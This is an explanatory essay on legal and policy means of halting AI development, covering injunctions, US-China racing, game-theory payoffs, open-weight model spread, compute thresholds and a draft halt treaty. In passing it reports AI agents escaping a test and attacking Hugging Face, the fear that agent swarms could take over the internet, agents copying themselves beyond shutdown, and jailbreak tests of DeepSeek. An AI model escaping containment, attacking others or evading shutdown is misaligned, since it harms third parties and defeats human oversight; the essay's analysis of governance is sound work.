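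The cryptocurrency exchange Binance tried something similar. It began in China, moved several times, and for years declined to name a headquarters. But it had American customers, and in 2023 it pleaded guilty to US crimes and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, served four months in an American prison.

If a state or country banned large training runs within its borders, a company would more plausibly do its next run elsewhere than move its offices. Legislators could prevent this by regulating the sale of the model instead of the location of the computers, provided the company still wanted to sell there.

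### Is a company too important to stop?

No rule of American law exempts a company from an injunction because many people depend on it. Courts do consider that dependence when they weigh the public interest and the balance of hardships, as the Supreme Court considered the Navy's needs in *Winter*. A state court has less freedom than a federal one. If a Florida judge stopped OpenAI from supplying the Defense Department, the company could argue that a state was interfering with federal operations, although the judge could avoid most of this problem by exempting government work.

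The BlackBerry case shows how dependence on a product can influence a lawsuit. In 2005, the patent company NTP sought an order that would have shut down most BlackBerry email service in the United States. The Justice Department asked the judge to ensure that government employees kept their service. The government's dependence was a reason to write exceptions into any order, but BlackBerry's maker still paid NTP $612.5 million in March 2006, before the judge ruled.

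AI companies also have powerful government customers. In 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. When President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, he gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Even an administration eager to punish the company thought the military needed time to replace it. However, the order also suggests that the government didn't consider Anthropic irreplaceable.

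The economic argument against a stop is strongest when the order would cover the whole industry. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up only 4% of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Without AI, some of the money and electricity would have gone to other uses, so growth would not necessarily have fallen by that much. But an order that made investors cancel data centers across the country could still put many people out of work.

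These costs often matter more to politicians than to judges. The Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok in January 2025, and President Trump then declined to enforce it for a year while he arranged a sale of the American business. TikTok had no legal right to that reprieve, but it had a huge American audience and a president who wanted to keep it running. OpenAI could receive similar political protection, especially if a long halt threatened the stock market or a military project.

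Stopping one company is easier to defend because its customers can go elsewhere. In November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, ruled out a federal bailout for the industry, saying that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. His reasoning is also a good argument against treating OpenAI as too important to stop.

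## If American companies were stopped, would Chinese companies continue?

Almost certainly, at least for now. But it doesn't follow that stopping American companies would be pointless. The full objection has four steps:

1. Chinese companies would carry on if American ones stopped.
2. They could reach the same capabilities without American work to build on.
3. The result would be at least as bad as if American companies had got there first.
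4. Stopping American companies would therefore achieve nothing.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and other Silicon Valley figures argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sacks made the argument on September 12, 2026, the day several heads of American AI companies called for slower development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of this objection but still wants companies to slow down. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Among the critics, Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted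 than demonstrated".

### Would the Chinese government let its companies continue?

The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. When Amodei and his rivals called for a slowdown, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). Singer attributes this partly to fear that the United States wants to contain China's economy. He thinks the Chinese position could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

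Chinese officials could plausibly stop their companies too, because they already restrain technology companies regularly. In 2021 they limited minors to three hours of online gaming in a normal week. Since 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with regulators before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. An American company needs no such permission. Under a Chinese government standard, companies are also supposed to check that at least 90% of a chatbot's sampled answers are acceptable, and an answer that undermines the state is not. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

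However, these rules mostly control the content that AI services show the public. The 2023 rules exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a Chinese laboratory can train a very dangerous model for internal use without going through this process. The rules show that the Chinese government could halt its companies' training runs, but they aren't evidence that it wants to.

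An American halt might either increase or reduce the Chinese government's desire to continue. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. If American companies stopped, Chinese officials would have less reason to fear falling behind, but they would also have their first real chance to take the lead. The chance to lead seems the stronger influence, unless they come to see the technology as dangerous to China itself.

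### How far could Chinese companies get on their own?

Early in 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four months to fourteen. If American companies stopped today and that pace held, Chinese companies would probably match the best American models within about a year. Getting much beyond them would be harder, because Chinese companies would have nobody ahead to learn from and far fewer chips than American companies.

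According to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has only about 7% as much computing capacity as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. The world's largest site had about that capacity in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since, according to Epoch AI. Horinger is therefore more than two years behind. Epoch expects it to reach 141,000 in early 2028, less than double its current capacity, while the record will have more than quadrupled by then if it keeps doubling at the same rate.

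The size of one site is only a rough guide to a country's computing power, since companies can spread a training run across several sites or rent computers abroad. But the gap in chip production is even larger. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips quickly. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two suggests that Nvidia produces roughly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028, Nvidia should have only 11 times as much memory but get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it would still produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei.

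Chinese chips are also harder to work with. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei chips had delayed training of an earlier DeepSeek model, and that DeepSeek was still running its finished models mostly on Western hardware. But the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, but thinks they can train on domestic ones at a higher cost. A shortage of Western chips would therefore slow Chinese companies but not stop them.

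### What American companies give their Chinese rivals

Some of the progress in Chinese models comes from distillation, which here means training on the answers of American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has an interest in making this accusation because it competes with these companies and supports tighter export controls. But the numbers are large enough to suggest that the companies found Claude's answers valuable.

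AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distill. This weakens the second step of the objection, though nobody knows by how much. Chinese researchers also make their own discoveries, and a halt on new American models would not require companies to withdraw existing ones. Distillation would help Chinese companies catch up with those models, but it would be much less useful for overtaking them.

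American companies also supply chips to Chinese developers, so American law can restrain those developers directly. The Commerce Department can forbid Nvidia to sell chips for a training run in Hangzhou, though no American judge could realistically halt the run itself. The government has used this power inconsistently. In August 2025, it let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). That December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China more powerful chips for a 25% share (FDD, *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025). Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases of some of these chips. In November 2026, the US tightened its restrictions on advanced chips again, according to BigGo Finance (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI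 at Third Summit*, 2026).

Whether Chinese companies could continue depends a great deal on American decisions about chip exports. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, delivered in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If a court or Congress stopped American training runs, Nvidia would look for other customers, and generous export rules could let the computing power move to China. Strict export controls would leave Chinese companies far short of it.

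### Would it be worse if China got there first?

In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei argues that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if Chinese projects avoided those risks, he argues, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

The first reason is less convincing after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. But there is some evidence that Chinese models have weaker safeguards. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models with a common technique for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. However, the center is part of a government that wants American companies to win, and its test measured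 misuse, not the risk of a model escaping control.

On the second reason, Bauschard asks what China would be leading in. Drones need factories, minerals and trained engineers, and a higher benchmark score provides none of them. He accepts that a system able to disable American weapons by hacking would be a serious advantage, but objects that Amodei doesn't specify how a lead in models would become a military one. He also finds it odd to warn that AI could escape human control while assuming that the Chinese state would keep control of it. This last objection seems a little unfair, since a government that doesn't know which will happen has reason to worry about both.

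The value of a delay also depends on what someone fears. Suppose American companies would build a system capable of escaping all human control in 12 months, and Chinese companies would do so in 19. Stopping the American companies would delay the danger by seven months. If losing access to newer American models slowed the Chinese companies by another six months, the delay would be 13 months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei himself says an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. The fourth step of the objection is therefore wrong if the main fear is losing control of AI and researchers use the time well. For someone who mainly fears Chinese military power, the same halt would give up the American lead for little in return.

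### When is continuing the best reply?

Game theory can show when fear of a rival is a good reason to continue. Suppose the American and Chinese governments each decide whether to restrain their companies or let them continue. If both restrain their companies, each government gets 6 points (the numbers are invented). If only one lets its companies continue, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets 3.

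When AI carries no risk of catastrophe, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the other side restrains its companies, and 3 instead of 0 if it doesn't. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides continue and get 3, although each would get 6 if both restrained their companies.

Now suppose unrestrained development could cause a catastrophe that costs each side 50 points, whichever side causes it. If each side that continues adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, its decision costs both sides an average of 2.5 points. If it adds 10, the cost is 5 points. The American payoffs would be as follows, and the Chinese ones are the mirror image:

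| What happens | No risk | Each side that continues adds 5 points of risk | Each side that continues adds 10 points of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the United States continues | 8 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Only China continues | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Both continue | 3 | −2 | −7 |

At 5 points of added risk, the best reply is to copy the other side. The United States does better by restraining its companies if China does the same (6 against 5.5), but better by continuing if China continues (−2 against −2.5). At 10 points, restraint is the best reply whatever the other side does. If China continues, the United States does badly either way, but worse if it continues too (−7 against −5). With these payoffs, the best reply changes at 4 points of added risk and again at 6.

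The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a second racing country adds as much risk as the first. If Chinese companies alone would make catastrophe certain, American restraint could delay it but not make it less likely. The second is that both governments know the risk. A government acts on the risk it believes in, so Chinese officials who really consider the warnings fearmongering will continue however high the risk actually is.

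The game also treats the two sides as equally advanced. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman dropped that assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions make a catastrophe less likely but slow the team down. A team's "enmity" is how bad it considers a rival's safe victory, from 0 (no worse than its own) to 1 (as bad as a catastrophe).

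When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of precaution equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to the maximum. Suppose full precautions would delay the leader by 14 months and it is seven months ahead. If enmity is 1, it takes half the precautions, which in this model means a 50% chance of catastrophe. Any more caution would tempt the second team to skip precautions and overtake it. If enmity is 0.5, the second team has less to gain from taking that risk, and the leader can take full precautions.

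Similarly, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because beyond that point the Chinese projects would pull ahead. In the model, a lead improves safety more when the rivals fear each other less. Surprisingly, teams also take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that can see it is just behind has a strong reason to gamble. However, the model assumes that one team's win decides the whole outcome and that teams choose their precautions only once, so it can't show how a long rivalry with treaties and inspections would develop.

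Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman challenge the case for racing in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). Advocates usually want the United States to race because they expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. But if it would, Katzke and Futerman argue, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack before the winner finishes. Racing also leaves less time to make sure anyone can control the system, and a government that did control it might become too powerful for its own democracy to restrain. They conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma" (the middle column of the table), in which each would prefer mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to.

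This argument works well against people who believe AI will give one country a decisive advantage, but less well against those who expect large but ordinary economic and military gains, since governments don't start wars to stop a rival from getting slightly better software. It also makes trust the central problem, so the value of an American halt depends partly on whether the American and Chinese governments can check on each other.

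### What Trump and Xi agreed

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on very little that would help restrain companies in both countries. At a summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails", BigGo Finance reported. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but not how to define it.

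The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It would go further than the agreement President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026) treats that earlier agreement as a starting point for cooperation.

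Neither summit is known to have produced a commitment to limit training, cap computing power or admit inspectors. The United States has been reluctant too. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's call for cooperation isn't a promise to slow down, but it makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders would refuse any deal, since the United States hasn't publicly offered one.

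The Institute for Progress recommends using the new dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement before anyone needs one. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that talking will be enough. They argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle Chinese progress unless China agrees to mutual limits. The chip figures suggest the threat would be credible. But throttling would also confirm the suspicion Singer describes, that American talk of safety is really about containing China.

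### Rules that don't depend on China

The objection that Chinese companies would continue is strongest against a permanent, unilateral halt meant to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system. It has very little force against most of what Florida and the other states want from OpenAI. If a judge orders the company to stop collecting young children's data without their parents' consent, Florida's children benefit whether or not a company in Beijing trains a larger model. The United States likewise bans lead paint on toys without waiting for every other country to do so.

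A state can also apply the same rule to Chinese companies that serve its residents. DeepSeek might ignore a Florida court, as it resisted the Italian regulator, but Florida could still take action against app stores and American companies that host DeepSeek's models. The Chinese government has proposed similar rules itself. Its December 2025 draft rules on human-like chatbots required a guardian's consent before a company could offer minors emotional companionship.

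If Florida barred minors from ChatGPT, some teenagers would switch to a less careful chatbot, Chinese or not. Suppose 20% moved to a service three times as dangerous. The remaining harm would be 60% of the original (0.2 × 3), so the rule would still prevent 40%. The rule would increase harm only if the share who switched, multiplied by the relative danger of the new service, exceeded one. For a service three times as dangerous, that means more than a third of the teenagers would have to switch.

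Security orders fall somewhere in between. An order that made OpenAI contain its agents properly would protect the next company in Hugging Face's position from OpenAI's agents, but not from Chinese ones. It would also slow OpenAI somewhat, though much less than a halt would, and companies have their own reasons not to let their agents attack strangers.

### Would other American companies continue?

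A court order against OpenAI alone would leave Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX free to carry on. Congress can solve that problem with a law that binds every American company at once, but there is no equally straightforward legal way to stop Chinese companies. The nonprofits are trying to do something similar to a law by suing five of the American companies together.

The companies have also discussed restraining themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He did not propose a halt, but a three-step plan to slow down:

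- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the problem of verifying it.

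Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX's AI business, wrote "Dario is right" within an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay later that day, Berkowitz reported. According to Perez, Altman also committed OpenAI to the evaluator arrangement. But nobody had defined "slow." Leicht points out that companies could measure it by a model's capabilities, by computing power, or by how they divide resources between running current models and building new ones. Meta's chief executive was not among the four leaders, and Leicht warns that almost as much risk remains if even one major developer refuses to take part.

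Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the matter to the industry. He notes that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. A leader can benefit from an agreement that keeps every company in its current position. But that doesn't explain why Musk and the others agreed, unless they hoped the leader would slow down most.

Six days after the essay appeared, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying customers nationwide. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for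 regulation.

The plaintiffs first have to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that companies behaving alike is not enough to support a case without facts that suggest they agreed to. Four executives publicly praising the same essay looks more like a shared opinion than a deal, especially when none of them said how much to slow down. The case would be much stronger if the companies set a common limit on training.

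Safety would be a poor antitrust defense for AI companies that agreed with each other to delay new models. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous and said that such arguments belonged in Congress. The AI companies would be making a very similar argument. They would face less legal risk if they shared information about a security flaw or adopted the same outside evaluators, since neither requires anyone to sell less.

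Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver to begin. Senator Josh Hawley, who wants strict rules for AI, said there was "no world" in which he would grant these companies an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Their suspicion is reasonable, because an exemption broad enough to let companies coordinate the release of models could also help them keep prices high and new competitors out.

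A statute that set the same limits for every company would avoid most of these problems, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other and none of them gains by refusing. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and pace frontier development more generally.

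President Trump has shown no interest in such a law. Huamani reported that he rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump's September accord with six AI companies, which also covers oversight by company boards, is voluntary. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

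## Can a law reach copies of a model that its maker no longer controls?

A law can reach copies outside the maker's control only through the people who hold them. If a judge ordered OpenAI to withdraw gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, the company could delete its own copies and ask websites to do the same. But the order wouldn't bind a student in Nairobi who saved the file last year, because she isn't a party to the case, and the model would still work on her computer.

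OpenAI couldn't order someone with a copy of its open-weight model to stop using it, because it published the model under a license that it can't revoke as long as the user follows the terms. A legislature has more power than a judge, since it can make possessing a model illegal for everyone in its territory. But the police would have to find the copies, and a model running offline sends no requests to intercept. Moody (2026) points out in *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* that copyright owners have a similar problem.

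### Billions of downloads

Most people who want an open-weight model get it from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models there and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of those downloads and Meta's Llama for 476 million. DeepSeek, OpenAI and the French company Mistral also publish widely used models.

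Qwen's lead has since grown. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 by mid-August, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion for Qwen, almost 50% more than Hugging Face recorded.

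Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so these figures don't show how many copies exist. An automated test that fetches the same model each night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company can download a model once and run it on thousands of machines. But even if only one in a thousand of this year's Qwen downloads left a lasting copy, there would be about two million new copies, far too many for any government to track down. Hugging Face also hosts 151,448 models that people have adapted from Qwen, which an order naming only the original would miss.

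Many people use these models for ordinary work. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that, among scientific papers from 2026 that used only one family of models, 44% used an open-weight family and 22% used Qwen. A ban on possession would make many researchers change their methods or break the law.

### From a laptop to a $250,000 server

A model runs well only if its weights fit in a computer's fast memory. Developers often publish weights at two bytes per parameter, but users can compress them to half a byte with a modest loss of quality. A model with 8 billion parameters then takes 4 GB and runs on an ordinary laptop. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs about 60 GB, which fits on one data-center chip or in a desktop computer with unusually large memory.

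DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs about 340 GB of memory even after compression. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can hold it, but the chips alone cost about $250,000 in 2025. People who can't afford that can rent a server by the hour. Most users don't need such a server, since models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

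### How far behind are the free models?

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models, whose makers do not release the weights, by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Open-weight models are further behind the frontier at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

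*How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag closed models by four to six months when the test questions are public, and by eight to ten months when they are private. The longer estimate may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

Even so, the best open-weight models are useful enough to compete for paying customers. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's business so large. Open-weight models can also do harm. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack, before users received the fixes.

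Models small enough for a home computer's graphics card take longer to catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that they matched the frontier within a year. If that still holds, an ability that only a hosted frontier model has today will reach anyone with a good server in four to ten months, and anyone with a gaming computer in about a year.

This is a serious problem when lawsuits are slow. Apple delayed the App Store order for 28 months. If an AI company delayed an order to withdraw a dangerous model for that long, people could probably download an equally capable one well before the order took effect. The order would still stop the company from profiting from the model and protect people who use only that company's product.

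### What a full shutdown would leave

Suppose governments ordered OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI businesses of Google, Meta and SpaceX to close tomorrow, and the companies obeyed. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would stop working, and nobody would receive their planned replacements. The published weights would survive, including Meta's and Google's. So would the research papers on how to train a model and the free software for doing it, although the companies' unpublished methods would be harder to obtain. Chips already sold would keep working for several years.

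By the estimates above, users would fall back on models about four to ten months behind today's best, and for many tasks they would barely notice the difference. But the surviving models would gradually go out of date, because few organizations besides Chinese companies have the computing power to train successors. Users could connect an old model to a search engine to give it recent information, or train it a little further on new examples, but neither would make it a new frontier model.

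Cheap service for huge numbers of people would also disappear. If one eight-chip server can handle 5,000 weekly users, replacing ChatGPT for its 1.2 billion users would take 240,000 servers and about $60 billion worth of chips. That many servers would need large data centers, which a government could easily find and close. Epoch AI also finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce it, so spare capacity is scarce.

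A shutdown could temporarily make some dangers worse. Criminals could keep using GLM 5.3 to attack software, while defenders would lose the stronger hosted models they use to find flaws first. A government concerned mainly with hacking would therefore have good reason to exempt defenders, as the Commerce Department eventually did when it let approved organizations use Mythos again.

### Where the law can still act

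The best time to restrict a model is before its maker publishes the weights. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models in July 2026. Nvidia organized an open letter against the idea. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. An American ban on publishing weights would do little by itself, because the most popular family of open-weight models is Chinese. But The Next Web reports that the Chinese government has been considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. If both governments acted, the supply of new open-weight models would shrink sharply, but existing ones would stay in circulation.

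After publication, governments can still put pressure on the businesses that people rely on to find, run or pay for a model:

| Business | What a government could require | What this would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Remove a model and its adapted versions | Saved copies, copies uploaded under new names, and foreign sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope |
| Cloud providers | Close a customer's account, or report very large training runs | Models on people's own machines and on foreign clouds |
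| App stores | Remove an app in one country | Websites, and software that people install without a store |
| Payment firms | Stop handling payments for a service | Free models, and services that take cryptocurrency |
| Chip makers | Refuse certain buyers, or build location checks into new chips | Chips already sold, and smuggled ones |
| Large data centers | Admit inspectors, or halt a training run | Small clusters and home computers |

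Hosting sites look like the most promising of these for models already in circulation, because downloads are concentrated in a small number of models. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of downloads. Removing a few hundred files would therefore make a big difference to casual users.

Policing the rest is much harder. Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but in July it was hosting more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). The same month, a European watchdog tested nine of the site's top image tools and found that seven would undress a woman when plainly asked (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

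Payment firms can help limit where people share models. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 while its payment processors were pressing it over explicit content. Its card processor cut it off that month anyway. People who already had the banned models could keep using them, but they had lost a popular place to share them. However, a payment firm can also cut off a lawful business without anything like a trial.

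An American judge usually can't order these businesses to help unless the plaintiff sues them or shows that they are knowingly helping a defendant disobey a court order. Federal law also protects websites from many claims over what their users upload. Perez proposes giving officials an emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level, including at cloud providers. That would work well against an agent running on rented servers, but not against one that has copied itself to a private machine.

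The effect of these measures depends on who is using the model. A teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate will often give up if the easy tools disappear. The measures are less effective against a criminal gang, which will keep a copy of the model and needs only one.

### Why a compute limit has to keep falling

A government can also try to prevent anyone from training a more dangerous model. Several laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. These thresholds are convenient because a company can calculate its compute before training, while nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do.

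Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in four years by one that takes 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. A law that still had a threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover the newer model.

Threefold is close to the most widely used estimate. Anson Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their plausible range ran from five months to fourteen, and the difference becomes enormous over four years. The last column below assumes a 100-day training run on H100 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second:

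| Fall in compute needed each year | Operations needed after four years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 11,600 |
| 1.8-fold | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |
| 3-fold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.3 × 10²³ | 15 |

Two recent models suggest that a threshold can fail even sooner. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2.5, which took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored almost as well on Epoch AI's index (148 against 150). The EU's threshold would cover GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5. This is only one pair of models, and Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. Chinese developers can also save compute by training their models on American models' answers, but regulators would still have to deal with the resulting models.

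Legislators can let an agency lower the threshold as methods improve. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes this for an international agency in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). But a lower threshold covers more universities and small companies, and eventually the agency would have to watch equipment that ordinary people own.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, have written a detailed plan for a global halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would each have a veto. Its main rules would be:

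- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only approved methods. Smaller runs need no permission.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.
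- Countries must stop research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

The plan deals with published weights by limiting further training. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using models that are already public. They count 50 to 100 models, some open and some closed, that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. But they think governments can still prevent anyone from making large improvements to public models. Even this very strict treaty would therefore leave today's copies running. It would also let companies keep offering existing services such as ChatGPT, under supervision, during the halt, which could last decades.

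*Could anyone verify it?* Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, and governments could look for old ones using sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

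The treaty has to restrict research as well as chips because better methods reduce the number of chips a training run needs. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a training run that now needs a cluster governments can find would need only about 140 chips in four years. At the fastest rate in the table, it would fit under the treaty's 16-chip limit by then. The paper argues that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the relevant research, so governments could interview them and monitor their jobs. That seems feasible for employees of large companies, but much less so for researchers whose own government secretly wants them to cheat.

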